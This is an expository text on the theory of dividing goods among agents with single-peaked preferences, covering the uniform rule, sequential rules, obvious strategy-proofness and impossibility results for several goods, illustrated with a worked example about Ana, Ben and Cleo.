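### Efficiency with one good

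Together the three want 15 hours, 3 more than are available. If somebody gets more than their ideal amount, somebody else must get less than theirs, and both gain if a little work passes from the first person to the second. An efficient division therefore gives nobody more than their ideal amount when hours are scarce. Conversely, any division with this property is efficient, because a person at or below their ideal amount can gain only by getting more hours, which leaves fewer for someone else who is also at or below theirs.

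The same argument applies in reverse when there is more work than people want in total, so nobody may get less than their ideal amount. With one good, efficiency is therefore the same as same-sidedness, which requires everybody's share to be on the same side of their ideal amount.

This is much less demanding than efficiency with two goods, where Ana and Ben could both gain by changing their shares of flour and oil together. With a single good, nobody can offer anything in return for an extra hour, so the ideal amounts alone determine which divisions are efficient. Usually many are. Here any division of the 12 hours is efficient if Ana gets at most 2, Ben at most 5 and Cleo at most 8, as in (0, 4, 8), (1, 4, 7) and (2, 5, 5).

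### The uniform rule

Most ways of choosing among the efficient divisions still reward lying. *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (Thomson, 2014) lists several that try to equalise people's sacrifices. One puts everyone the same distance from their ideal amount, except that nobody's share can go below zero. It would give Ana, Ben and Cleo 1, 4 and 7 hours. But if Ben claimed an ideal of 6, the total shortfall would be 4 hours instead of 3, and he would get $6 - 4/3$, or about 4.67 hours, which is closer to the 5 he really wants.

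The uniform rule avoids this problem by setting one limit for everybody. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s ideal amount and $\Omega$ is the supply, agent $i$ gets

$$u_i = \begin{cases} \min\{p_i, \lambda\} & \text{if } \sum_j p_j \ge \Omega, \\ \max\{p_i, \lambda\} & \text{if } \sum_j p_j \le \Omega, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is chosen so that the shares add up to $\Omega$. In the example $\lambda = 5$, and the division is (2, 5, 5). If the ideal amounts were 1, 2 and 7 hours, there would be 2 hours too many. Then $\lambda$ would be 2.5 and would act as a minimum, so the division would be (2.5, 2.5, 7).

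Only Cleo falls short of her ideal amount in the division (2, 5, 5), and she cannot get more by changing her report. The limit stays at 5 if she claims more than 8 hours, and she gets less than 5 if she claims less than 5. Given the others' reports, her option set runs from 3.5 to 5 hours, and she likes 5 best.

Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous. The result still holds if envy-freeness, the requirement that nobody prefer another person's share to their own, replaces anonymity. Ching (1994), in *An alternative characterization of the uniform rule*, strengthened both results by showing that equal treatment of equals can replace either condition. It concerns only agents with the same preference, and both anonymity and envy-freeness imply it.

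Each of the three conditions is needed. Equal division fails only efficiency, the proportional rule fails only strategy-proofness, and a serial dictatorship fails only equal treatment. However, *An Axiomatization of the Uniform Rule without the Pareto Principle* (Ching, 2010) replaces efficiency with continuity and a condition under which irrelevant agents receive nothing.

### Why a share depends only on the peak

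Ben's preference contains more information than his ideal of 5 hours. For example, he may prefer 4 hours to 7, or 7 to 4. If a rule is strategy-proof and efficient, his share cannot depend on this extra information.

Suppose hours are scarce and two preferences with the same peak of 5 lead to different shares for Ben, while the others' reports stay the same. Since the ideal amounts have not changed, efficiency requires both shares to be at most 5, so the larger share is better for him under either preference. If his true preference leads to the smaller share, he can gain by reporting the other, which violates strategy-proofness. The argument is the same when there is too much work. It works only for one good, because two bundles of several goods can lie on the same side of the peak without either being closer to it in every good.

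A rule with this property is own-peak-only, and the property determines the shape of an agent's option set. Suppose that Ben could get 3 hours or 7 hours but nothing in between. With an ideal of 5 he might prefer either, and a strategy-proof rule would have to give him the one he preferred. His share would then depend on more than his peak. So the option set has no gaps. It is an interval from some lower limit $a_i$ to some upper limit $b_i$, both of which depend only on the others' reports, and agent $i$ gets the point in it closest to the peak:

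$$f_i(R) = \text{median}\,\{\,a_i(R_{-i}),\; b_i(R_{-i}),\; p(R_i)\,\}.$$

Sprumont derived this formula slightly differently, by proving that a small change in an agent's preference cannot make the agent's share jump.

Equal treatment then determines the limits. If all three people have the same preference, with an ideal amount of 12 hours, each gets 4. Ana's upper limit is therefore 4 when the other two want everything, and her lower limit is 0, because efficiency requires that she get nothing if she wants nothing. If her ideal amount is 2 instead, she gets 2. Ben and Cleo still have the same preference, so they get 5 each.

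Ben's upper limit against these reports is therefore 5, and he still gets 5 if his ideal amount falls to 5. Ana still gets 2 after this change, because her upper limit against Ben's new report is also 4. (If he had changed his report before she did, all three would have stayed at 4 hours.) That leaves 5 hours for Cleo. Since she gets 5 when she wants 12, her upper limit is 5, and she also gets 5 when she wants only 8. Efficiency then requires that Ana get 2 of the remaining 7 hours and Ben get 5. The result is the uniform division, and Sprumont's proof uses the same kind of recursion for every profile.

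### Sequential rules

Equal treatment is not always appropriate. Ana may have worked in the shop for years, or her contract may promise her a minimum number of hours. In *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules*, Barberà, Jackson and Neme (1997) studied rules for such cases, in which people begin with claims to minimum or maximum amounts or have different priorities. They arrived at a large family called the sequential rules.

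A sequential rule has two reference divisions of the supply. The one for scarcity is the division it selects when everybody wants the whole supply, and the one for excess is the division it selects when everybody wants nothing. At any other profile, the rule compares the sum of the ideal amounts with the supply to choose a reference division, then adjusts that division in rounds.

Let the reference for scarcity be (6, 3, 3). The ideal amounts are 2, 5 and 8 hours, so the work is scarce, and the rule proceeds as follows.

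1. Ana wants 2 hours, which is no more than the 6 in her reference share. She gets her 2 hours and leaves the process. Ben and Cleo want more than their reference shares, so they stay.
2. Ana has released 4 hours. This particular rule splits them equally, so Ben and Cleo can now count on 5 hours each. Ben wants exactly 5, so he takes them and leaves.
3. Ben has released nothing, so Cleo's guaranteed amount stays at 5 hours, and she receives that.

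The division is (2, 5, 5). If Ben had wanted only 4 hours, he would have left with 4, and Cleo's guaranteed amount would have risen to 6. In every round, either someone leaves or the process stops, so it ends after at most $n$ rounds, as Bonifacio (2025) notes in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*.

In the case of excess, the corrections are reversed. Suppose the reference is again (6, 3, 3), but the ideal amounts are 8, 1 and 2. Ana wants at least her reference share, so she gets her ideal 8 hours. That is 2 more than her reference share, so Ben's and Cleo's shares each fall from 3 hours to 2. Cleo now has the 2 hours she wants, and Ben has to work 2 hours although he would prefer 1. Nobody gets less than their ideal amount, so the division is efficient.

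The uniform rule is the sequential rule that starts from equal division in both cases and splits every correction equally. At ideal amounts of 2, 5 and 8, it gives the same result as the rule that starts from (6, 3, 3), because Ana wants only 2 hours and doesn't benefit from a larger starting share. If she wanted 5 hours, the uniform rule would give everyone 4, while the other rule would give Ana 5 and the others 3.5 each.

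The two reference divisions may also differ. If they are (6, 3, 3) under scarcity and (2, 5, 5) under excess, Ana can get any amount from 2 to 6 hours by asking for it, whatever the others report. *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2023) describes an agent with such a range as having "inordinate power". At the extreme, references of (12, 0, 0) under scarcity and (0, 0, 12) under excess, with every correction going first to Ben, produce a serial dictatorship in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo. If the two references are the same, however, nobody ends up worse off than with their reference share.

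The corrections need not be equal splits, but under scarcity the guaranteed amounts of those who remain must never fall from one round to the next. Also, if Cleo's guaranteed amount is below her ideal, it must stay the same when she claims a larger ideal, since otherwise she could gain by exaggerating.

Barberà, Jackson and Neme proved that a rule is strategy-proof, efficient and replacement monotonic exactly when it is a sequential rule. Sequential rules are strategy-proof because an agent's guaranteed amount moves towards their ideal amount and never past it, so lying cannot help. They are efficient because everybody ends up on the same side of their ideal amount. They are replacement monotonic because when one agent takes less, the hours released can only raise the shares of the others.

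### What replacement monotonicity excludes

Many strategy-proof and efficient rules are not sequential. Massó and Neme (2007), in *Bribe-proof Rules in the Division Problem*, give an example in which Ana always gets her ideal amount, and that amount determines who chooses next. With 12 hours to divide, Ben chooses next if Ana wants at least 6, and Cleo does otherwise. Suppose Ben and Cleo both want all 12. If Ana wants 3 hours, the division is (3, 0, 9), but if she wants 9, it is (9, 3, 0). Nobody can profit from lying and the division is always efficient, but Ben gains hours when Ana takes more, which replacement monotonicity forbids.

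In another of their examples, Ana gets only what Ben and Cleo leave. If she likes working 0 hours at least as much as working 12, Ben chooses first; otherwise, Cleo does. Suppose Ana's ideal is 6 hours, she prefers 0 to 12, and the others each want 12. Ben gets all 12 hours. If Ana claims to prefer 12 to 0, Cleo gets them instead, and Ana still gets nothing. So Ana has no reason to lie on her own. But Cleo could promise her 6 of the 12 hours in return for the lie, and both would be better off.

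Massó and Neme call a rule bribe-proof if no group can have some of its members misreport and then redistribute the group's total so that every member who misreports is better off and no other member is worse off. All sequential rules are bribe-proof, but so is the first rule above, in which Ana's choice decides who goes next. A rule is bribe-proof exactly when it is efficient and strategy-proof and satisfies a weaker form of replacement monotonicity, which does not apply when the agent whose preference changes gets their ideal amount both before and after the change.

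Replacement monotonicity is therefore stronger than needed to prevent lies or even bribes. It adds a kind of solidarity, since a change in one person's preference cannot help one colleague and hurt another. It also yields a family of rules that is simple to describe.

### Making honesty obvious

Ben may not realise that he can't gain by lying under a strategy-proof rule. Under the uniform rule, an honest claim of 5 hours gives him only 4 if Ana and Cleo both claim 12, while a false claim of 6 gives him exactly 5 if Ana claims 2 and Cleo claims 12. An honest claim would also give him 5 in the second case, but to see this he has to compare his two claims separately for each pair of reports the others might make.

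Shengwu Li proposed a stronger condition in 2017 for people who find such reasoning difficult. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if some step-by-step procedure carries it out in which, whenever a person has to choose, the worst result that can follow from honesty is at least as good as the best result that can follow from a lie. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that every sequential rule meets this condition when the good comes in whole units, such as full hours. (They chose whole units to avoid the technical difficulties of games in which people can choose from a continuum.)

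Under the rule with the reference division (6, 3, 3) for both scarcity and excess, each person first says in turn whether they want exactly their reference share, more, or less. Anyone who wants exactly that share gets it and is finished. Ana wants less than 6, while Ben and Cleo want more than 3. The rule then moves one hour at a time from a person who wants less to a person who wants more, and after each transfer both can stop at their new amount or continue. After four transfers, two to Ben and two to Cleo, Ana has 2 hours and Ben has 5, so both stop. Nobody else wants to give up hours, so the procedure ends with (2, 5, 5).

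At every point, if Cleo asks for more, at worst she keeps her current amount. If she stops or asks for less, she can't get more than that. So when her ideal is higher, asking for more is obviously right, and she doesn't need to think about Ana or Ben. Nobody has to watch the others' moves, and Arribillaga and colleagues point out that people could take part remotely through a website.

Sequential rules with two different references need an extra stage at the start, because there is no single share to offer. In this stage, the procedure offers intervals of guaranteed amounts to the people who have them and updates the two references after each answer until the two are equal. The result is notable because obvious strategy-proofness is often much harder to achieve than strategy-proofness. Li showed, for example, that the best-known strategy-proof rule for swapping houses is not obviously strategy-proof.

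### Beyond single-peaked preferences

These results all depend on preferences that get steadily worse on both sides of the peak. A 1998 theorem by Ching and Shigehiro Serizawa, cited by Massó and Neme (2002) in *A Maximal Domain of Preferences for Tops-Only Rules in the Division Problem*, establishes how far this assumption can be relaxed. If a rule must be strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric whatever the supply, the largest possible class of preferences is the single-plateaued ones. These differ from single-peaked preferences only in allowing a range of equally good best amounts.

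Real preferences may not be single-peaked. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, give the example of farmers who share irrigation water. Each farmer has one best amount, but loses a subsidy if their water use falls within a certain band. A farmer may then prefer both a little less and a little more water to an amount inside the band. Arribillaga and Bonifacio require only that each preference have a unique maximum.

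Same-sidedness no longer guarantees efficiency in this case. Suppose Ana and Ben are farmers with ideal amounts of 7 and 5 units of water, and 10 units are available. The division (6, 4) gives neither more than their ideal amount, so it is same-sided. But if 4 units fall in Ben's band and he would rather have 3, both prefer (7, 3). Finding the efficient divisions again requires more information than the ideal amounts.

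With such preferences, no rule is strategy-proof, efficient and consistent with the equal division lower bound, which requires that nobody get an amount they like less than an equal share. The uniform rule meets all three conditions when preferences are single-peaked. For two people, the proof treats the division as a vote. Ana's amount determines Ben's, so choosing a division means choosing one point on a line. Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg had shown in 1990 that any strategy-proof and efficient rule for such a choice is dictatorial if all continuous preferences are possible. A dictator can leave the other person with an amount they like less than an equal share, which violates the lower bound. For three or more people, suppose one person's ideal amount is exactly an equal share. The lower bound then guarantees that person this amount, and the others face the same problem with one person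 fewer.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio then tried a weaker condition than strategy-proofness, based on work by Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill. A profitable lie counts as an obvious manipulation if every amount it could lead to is better for the liar than some amount that honesty could lead to. A rule is non-obviously manipulable if it allows no such lies, although it may allow other profitable ones. With two people, an efficient rule that meets this condition is still dictatorial if it is also own-peak-only. Own-peak-onliness has to be assumed here because it no longer follows from the other conditions.

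The first step of the proof shows that at least one of the two always gets their ideal amount. Suppose neither does. If Ana got hers, Ben would get a different amount than he does now. Ben could have a preference with the same peak that ranks this new amount above his current one, and by own-peak-onliness the division would be the same if he did. Both would then gain from giving Ana her ideal amount, so the division would be inefficient.

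The last step is to show that the privilege cannot pass from one person to the other. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same ideal amount, which is not half the supply, and Ana gets it. Ben gets the rest, which may be the amount he likes least. If Ben could deny Ana her ideal amount by reporting something else, that report would never give him this leftover, whatever Ana reported. Every result of the lie would then be better for him than the leftover he can get by telling the truth, so the lie would be an obvious manipulation. Arribillaga and Bonifacio extend this argument to show that the same person is privileged at every profile.

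With three or more people, efficiency and own-peak-onliness are incompatible with non-bossiness, even without any condition on lying. These impossibilities hold as long as, for any two amounts, some admissible preference ranks one first and the other last. Single-peaked preferences do not meet this condition, because their worst amount is always either nothing or the whole supply.

Replacing efficiency with unanimity allows other rules. Arribillaga and Bonifacio characterise all rules that are unanimous, non-obviously manipulable and own-peak-only and that give an equal share to anyone whose ideal amount is an equal share. They call these rules agreeable. An agreeable rule selects a group of agents whose ideal amounts add up to the sum of their equal shares, gives them their ideal amounts and gives everyone else an equal share. It must select all the agents whenever possible, which makes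 it unanimous. If no group qualifies, everyone gets an equal share.

In the 12-hour example, an agreeable rule could select Ana and Ben whenever their ideal amounts add up to 8 and the whole group doesn't qualify. If Ana, Ben and Cleo want 2, 6 and 8 hours, they get 2, 6 and 4. If Ben wants only 5, no group qualifies, and everybody gets 4. Ana could then do better by claiming an ideal of 3, since $3 + 5 = 8$ and she would get 3 hours, closer to her true ideal of 2. This lie isn't an obvious manipulation, because with other reports from Ben and Cleo it could also leave her with 4 hours, the worst she could get by telling the truth.

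The uniform rule is not agreeable, and with general preferences it has obvious manipulations. Suppose Ben's ideal is 5 hours but 4.5 is the worst amount for him. If he reports honestly, he gets 4.5 when Ana wants 3 and Cleo wants 12. If he claims an ideal of 4, he gets 4 whatever the others report.

The wider scope of agreeable rules comes with a large loss of efficiency. At ideal amounts of 2, 5 and 8, every agreeable rule gives each person 4 hours. If their preferences are in fact single-peaked, all three would be better off with the uniform division (2, 5, 5). Unanimity does not prevent this, because it applies only when the ideal amounts add up to exactly 12.

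## Unanimity in place of efficiency

With one good, many strategy-proof and efficient rules have no dictator. One way to divide several goods is to apply one of these rules to each good separately. Nobody can then gain by lying, but the resulting division can be worse for everyone than some other division.

### Priority for different goods

Suppose the cooperative has 10 kilos of flour and 10 litres of oil. Ana and Ben both have the peak (8, 8), and each person's loss is the sum of the squared distances from the two ideal amounts. Ana has priority for flour and Ben has priority for oil. Ana takes 8 kilos of flour and Ben takes 8 litres of oil, so Ana ends up with (8, 2) and Ben with (2, 8). Each has a loss of $0^2 + 6^2 = 36$. If they split both goods equally, each would get (5, 5) and have a loss of only $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$.

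This rule is strategy-proof. Given Ben's report, Ana's option set contains every bundle with 2 litres of oil, and 8 kilos is her best amount of flour however much oil comes with it. The same reasoning applies to Ben. Neither of them always gets their peak, so the rule is not dictatorial. The division of each good, taken separately, cannot be improved, because both goods are scarce and nobody gets more than 8 units of either.

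The waste comes from not trading flour for oil. At (8, 2), Ana would lose almost nothing by giving up a little flour and gain a lot from a little more oil, and Ben is in the opposite position. If they swap $t$ kilos of flour for $t$ litres of oil, each has a loss of $t^2 + (6-t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 3$, where both goods are divided equally.

Adding a round of trade at the end would give Ana a reason to exaggerate, because she could trade any extra flour she claimed for oil. Suppose that after Ana and Ben have used their priorities, the rule makes them swap equal amounts of flour and oil, choosing the amount that minimises the sum of their reported losses. If both are honest, they swap 3 units and end with (5, 5) each. If Ana instead claims an ideal of 10 kilos of flour, she starts with (10, 2), the rule makes them swap 3.5 units, and she ends with (6.5, 5.5). Her true loss falls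 from 18 to 8.5, while Ben's rises to 32.5.

### The impossibility with ideal amounts

For two people, Amorós's theorem implies that no other way of adding trade can solve this problem. As Anno states it, the only efficient strategy-proof rules in this case are the one that always gives Ana her peak and the one that always gives Ben his.

Morimoto and colleagues point out that a division between two people can again be treated as a vote, which gives one way to see why the theorem holds. Kim Border and James Jordan's 1983 theorem about votes on several issues at once implies that any strategy-proof and efficient rule for two people must divide each good separately. Each good then has its own strategy-proof and efficient rule. Since replacement monotonicity always holds with two people, each of these rules must be sequential, with one reference division for scarcity and another for excess.

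It remains to find the reference divisions, and profiles with extreme peaks are enough for this.

1. Let both people want all the flour and all the oil. They then get their reference shares for scarcity. If each of them has some of at least one good, there are preferences with these same peaks under which both would gain by trading flour for oil. The rule cannot respond to such preferences, because it divides each good separately. The only efficient possibility is that one person gets everything. Suppose it is Ana.
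2. Now let both want all the flour and none of the oil. Ana still gets all the flour. If she also had to take some oil, she could offer Ben a little flour on condition that he took a little of her oil as well, and for some preferences both would gain. So she must get no oil.
3. The same argument with the goods exchanged shows that she must get no flour when both want all the oil and none of the flour.

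Ana's reference share of each good is therefore all of it under scarcity and none of it under excess. Under a sequential rule with these references, she always gets her ideal amount of each good, so she is a dictator. The split-priority rule fails at the first step because, when both want everything, it gives Ana all the flour and Ben all the oil, and both may well prefer a mixture.

For larger groups, Bonifacio (2015), in *Pareto dominant strategy-proof rules with multiple commodities*, gives a short proof that no strategy-proof and efficient rule satisfies equal treatment, which requires that two agents with the same preference get bundles they find equally good. The proof uses the fact that the classical preferences in exchange theory are a special case of multidimensional single-peaked preferences. If more is always better, the peak is the whole supply. A bundle between the peak and another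 bundle $y$ contains at least as much of every good as $y$ and more of at least one, so the agent prefers it.

If a rule had all three properties for every profile of multidimensional single-peaked preferences, it would keep them when used only for people with classical preferences, who always want more. It would remain strategy-proof because there would be fewer possible lies, and it would still satisfy efficiency and equal treatment because these properties concern one profile at a time. But Serizawa proved that no rule has all three properties for classical preferences, so no rule has them for multidimensional single-peaked preferences either.

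Other results from exchange theory carry over by the same argument. Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025), in *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness in a private goods allotment*, use it to show that when people have entitlements (fixed bundles that add up to the supply), no strategy-proof and efficient rule can always give everyone something they like at least as much as their entitlement. Momi's general theorem also carries over, so any strategy-proof and efficient rule must be alternately dictatorial when everyone has classical preferences.

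### Two weaker requirements

One response to these impossibilities is to give up efficiency but keep the part of it that depends only on ideal amounts. A rule $f$ is *same-sided* if, for every profile $R$ and every good $\ell$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_j p_\ell(R_j) \ge \Omega_\ell \;&\Rightarrow\; f_{i\ell}(R) \le p_\ell(R_i) \text{ for every agent } i, \\
\sum_j p_\ell(R_j) \le \Omega_\ell \;&\Rightarrow\; f_{i\ell}(R) \ge p_\ell(R_i) \text{ for every agent } i.
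\end{aligned}$$

Chatterji and colleagues relate this condition to markets with fixed prices, where demand and supply may differ. The short side gets what it wants, and everyone on the long side has to accept a change in the same direction. They also see the condition as a form of fairness, since nobody has to take too much flour while somebody else gets too little.

A rule is *unanimous* if, for every profile $R$,

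$$\sum_j p(R_j) = \Omega \;\Rightarrow\; f_i(R) = p(R_i) \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Unanimity applies only when the peaks add up to exactly the supply of every good. Suppose there are 10 kilos of flour and 6 litres of oil, Ana wants 7 kilos and 2 litres, and Ben wants 3 kilos and 3 litres. Their peaks use up the flour but leave a litre of oil, so unanimity doesn't restrict how either good is divided. A same-sided rule would still have to give Ana 7 kilos of flour and Ben 3.

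**Every efficient rule is same-sided.** The argument is the same as for one good. If a division is not same-sided, a small transfer of one good between two people brings both closer to their ideal amounts of it. Their amounts of the other goods stay the same, so each new bundle lies between its owner's peak and the old bundle. Both people therefore prefer their new bundles, so the original division was inefficient.

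Every same-sided rule is unanimous. If the peaks for each good add up to exactly the amount available, both parts of the definition apply to every good, so nobody may get more or less than their peak.

Neither statement is true in reverse. The split-priority rule is same-sided at every profile but, as the example showed, not efficient. It is same-sided because the person with priority gets exactly their ideal amount and the other person gets the rest, which is at most that person's ideal amount under scarcity and at least that amount under excess.

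Morimoto and colleagues use the proportional rule to make the same point. If Ana and Ben both want all 10 units of each good, the rule gives each of them (5, 5). Suppose Ana's loss is four times her squared shortfall of flour plus her squared shortfall of oil, and Ben's is the same with flour and oil swapped. Each then has a loss of 125. If Ana gives Ben one litre of oil for one kilo of flour, both losses fall to 100.

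A unanimous rule need not be same-sided. For example, a rule could give people their peaks whenever these exactly use up the supply and otherwise give everyone a fixed share. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 units of one good, and their fixed shares are 5 each. If Ana wants 8 and Ben wants 3, the good is scarce, but Ben gets 2 units more than he wants.

This rule is also manipulable. If Ana reports 7 instead of 8, the reported peaks fit, because $7 + 3 = 10$. She gets 7 units, which is closer to her true ideal than 5. Her option set against Ben's report contains only 5 and 7, and the rule gives her 7 only if she reports exactly 7. If her ideal were 6.9 or 7.1 and she reported it truthfully, she would get 5.

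### When the conditions have force

Same-sidedness makes sense only if an agent's ideal amount of a good does not depend on how much the agent has of the other goods. Multidimensional single-peakedness guarantees this. Chatterji and colleagues note that for more general classes of preferences, neither efficiency nor same-sidedness implies the other.

The first implication can fail when someone wants two goods in a fixed ratio. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide 10 kilos of flour and 4 litres of oil. Ana is a baker who wants 2 kilos of flour for every litre of oil, and her peak is (8, 4). Ben's peak is (1, 2), and Cleo's ideal amount of flour is 2 kilos. If they choose in the order Ben, Ana, Cleo, Ben takes his peak and leaves (9, 2). With only 2 litres of oil left, Ana takes 4 kilos of flour, and Cleo has to take the other 5. This division is efficient, since any other would make Ben or Ana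 worse off. But Cleo gets more flour than she wants even though the ideal amounts add up to 11 kilos, which exceeds the supply. Comparing that sum with the supply is misleading because it counts the 8 kilos Ana would want with 4 litres of oil, and she gets only 2 litres.

If more is always better, every rule satisfies both same-sidedness and unanimity. Everybody's peak is then the whole supply $\Omega$, so the peaks of $n$ people add up to $n\Omega$. With two or more people, this never equals $\Omega$, so unanimity never applies. Same-sidedness requires only that nobody get more than the whole supply, and nobody can.

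Unanimity imposes nothing on a rule used only for people who always want more, so it would have been useless as a substitute for efficiency in the exchange economies discussed earlier. For the same reason, Bonifacio's argument does not exclude strategy-proof, unanimous rules that satisfy equal treatment. Among people who always want more, such a rule only has to meet strategy-proofness and equal treatment, and equal division satisfies both.

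### Is unanimity the right thing to keep?

Amorós and Adachi (2010), in *The uniform rule with several commodities*, require same-sidedness, while Morimoto and colleagues require only unanimity. According to Anno, Amorós defended the stronger condition by pointing out that it excludes rules that are easy to improve. If a rule doesn't give people their peaks at a profile where the peaks fit, one can make some people better off and nobody worse off by changing the division only at that profile.

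Anno replies that the improved rule may no longer be strategy-proof. For example, equal division is strategy-proof but not unanimous. If we improve it by giving people their peaks whenever these fit, we get the rule under which Ana gained by reporting 7. Anno also sees no theoretical reason to treat the profiles at which the peaks fit as exceptions. With two people, a strategy-proof rule without a dictator must be inefficient at some profiles, and unanimity only restricts which ones.

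The second objection has a practical answer. The profiles where unanimity applies are the only ones at which everyone can have their favourite bundle at the same time, and people would find it hard to accept a rule that refused them this. Anno also answers part of the first objection by proving that if a rule for two people is strategy-proof and unanimous, no other strategy-proof rule is at least as good for both of them at every profile. Anno and Sasaki (2013) study this approach, which compares strategy-proof rules only with each other, in *Second-best efficiency of allocation rules*.

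The result applies even to the split-priority rule. Ana and Ben would both be better off with (5, 5) when their peaks are (8, 8), but any other strategy-proof rule makes at least one of them worse off at some profile. So for two people, requiring unanimity does not lead to a rule that another strategy-proof rule could improve on without making someone worse off at some profile.

### From unanimity to same-sidedness

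Unanimity looks much weaker than same-sidedness, because it applies only when the ideal amounts of every good add up exactly. Morimoto and colleagues prove that the difference disappears for rules that are also strategy-proof and non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what others receive without changing their own bundle. **Every strategy-proof, unanimous and non-bossy rule is same-sided.**

The idea is to start from a division that violates same-sidedness and change people's preferences one at a time without changing the division. At the end, the peaks add up exactly to the supply, but people still don't get their peaks.

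Suppose the supply is (10, 6), and Ana, Ben and Cleo have ideal amounts of flour of 6, 2 and 1 kilos. These add up to 9 kilos, one less than the supply, so a same-sided rule would give nobody less flour than their ideal amount. Suppose the rule instead gives Ana (3, 1), Ben (4, 3) and Cleo (3, 2). Ana is then 3 kilos short of flour, while Ben has 2 kilos too many. Their ideal amounts of oil can be anything.

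First, we replace Cleo's preference with one whose peak is (3, 2), the bundle she already has. The others' reports are the same, so (3, 2) is still in her option set, and a strategy-proof rule has to give her the peak if it is in that set. She therefore keeps (3, 2), and by non-bossiness Ana and Ben also keep what they have.

Next, suppose Ana's preference changes to one with the peak (5, 1). This peak has the same amount of oil as she now receives, and its 5 kilos of flour lie between the 3 she receives and the 6 she originally wanted. Suppose also that, under the new preference, the bundles she likes at least as much as (3, 1) form a thin region around the line segment from (3, 1) to (5, 1). If the region is thin enough, her old preference also ranks (3, 1) below every other bundle in it.

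Ana still gets (3, 1) after this change. Suppose she got some other bundle. Her old report would give her (3, 1), so by strategy-proofness she must like the other bundle at least as much as (3, 1) under her new preference. It therefore lies in the thin region, and her old preference ranks it above (3, 1). But then she could have gained by reporting her new preference when her old one was true, which contradicts strategy-proofness. Since her bundle is unchanged, non-bossiness again implies that everyone else's is too.

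Finally, do the same for Ben, with a new peak of (2, 3). He keeps (4, 3), and the others keep their bundles.

| | Bundle received throughout | New peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Ben | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Cleo | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Total | (10, 6) | (10, 6) |

The new peaks use up both goods exactly, so unanimity requires that everyone receive their peak. Ana should get 5 kilos of flour and Ben 2, but they still have 3 and 4. The rule therefore could not have produced the original division.

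The proof works the same way with other numbers. If the ideal amounts of a good add up to no more than the supply and one person gets less than their ideal amount, another must get more than theirs. Let d be any positive amount no larger than either gap. The first person's new ideal amount is what they receive plus d, and the second person's is what they receive minus d. Every other ideal amount, for every person and every good, becomes the amount the person already receives. The new ideal amounts of each good then add up to its supply. If the good is scarce and someone gets more than their ideal amount, the same construction works with the two people's roles exchanged.

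This proof requires non-bossiness. Without it, a change in Cleo's preference could change Ana's and Ben's bundles but not her own, and the later steps would no longer start from the division in question.

With two people, non-bossiness holds automatically, because Ben gets whatever Ana does not. A strategy-proof rule for two people is therefore unanimous exactly when it is same-sided. The rule with fixed shares of 5 was unanimous but not same-sided, since it gave Ben too much of a scarce good, so it had to be manipulable. No other fixed shares could have made it strategy-proof.

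## What monotonicity requires

For three or more people, the proof that strategy-proof, unanimous rules are same-sided relies on non-bossiness. Bonifacio's results for several goods rely on a stronger condition, replacement monotonicity. Economists use "monotonicity" for several conditions, four of which matter here.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing preferences | A person prefers any bundle with more of one good and no less of the others. | Ana prefers (6, 3) to (5, 3). |
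| Replacement monotonicity | If one person's report changes and their share of a good does not fall, nobody else's share of it rises, and conversely. | Ana's new report raises her flour from 4 kilos to 6, so neither Ben nor Cleo may get more flour than before. |
| Resource monotonicity | When the supply grows, nobody's share of any good falls. | 12 kilos of flour arrive instead of 10, and Ben still gets at least the 3 kilos he had. |
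| Maskin monotonicity | If preferences change but nobody's bundle falls in their own ranking, the division stays the same. | Ana's bundle (5, 4) becomes her favourite and nobody else's preferences change, so everyone keeps what they have. |

The exchange theorems depend on preferences being increasing, which is an assumption about tastes, while the other monotonicity conditions are requirements on rules. Resource monotonicity compares different supplies, so it does not apply to a rule for one fixed supply.

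### Replacement monotonicity good by good

A rule $f$ is replacement monotonic if, for every profile $R$, every agent $i$, every alternative report $R'_i$, every good $\ell$ and every other agent $j$,

$$\begin{aligned}
f_{i\ell}(R'_i, R_{-i}) \ge f_{i\ell}(R) \;&\Rightarrow\; f_{j\ell}(R'_i, R_{-i}) \le f_{j\ell}(R), \\
f_{i\ell}(R'_i, R_{-i}) \le f_{i\ell}(R) \;&\Rightarrow\; f_{j\ell}(R'_i, R_{-i}) \ge f_{j\ell}(R).
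\end{aligned}$$

The direction of change can differ between goods. If Ana gets more flour and less oil after a new report, Ben and Cleo must get no more flour and no less oil than before.

If Ana's share of the flour stays the same, both lines apply, so Ben's and Cleo's shares can neither rise nor fall. **If one agent's share of a good is unchanged, so is everyone else's share of that good.** This implies non-bossiness, because if Ana's whole bundle is unchanged, her share of every good is unchanged, and therefore so is everyone else's.

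The condition also limits how much one person can affect another. If Ana gets 2 more kilos of flour, the others lose 2 kilos in total. Since none of them may gain, none of them can lose more than 2. Without the condition, Ben might lose 6 kilos while Cleo gained 4.

With two people, every rule is replacement monotonic, because Ben loses whatever flour Ana gains. This is true even if the rule uses Ana's ideal amount of oil to decide how much flour she gets.

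### A rule that switches the order

With three people, replacement monotonicity is stronger than non-bossiness, even for rules that are strategy-proof and efficient. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are dividing 10 kilos of flour and 10 litres of oil, and Ana takes her peak first. If she takes at most half of the flour, Ben chooses next and Cleo gets the remainder. If she takes more than half, Cleo chooses next and Ben gets the remainder.

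Ben and Cleo both have the peak (6, 6). Ana's peak moves from (4, 4) to (6, 4).

| Ana's peak | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |
| (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 6) |

Ana gets 4 litres of oil in both cases, but Ben loses 6 litres and Cleo gains 6, which replacement monotonicity does not allow. The division of the flour violates it too, because Cleo's share rises along with Ana's.

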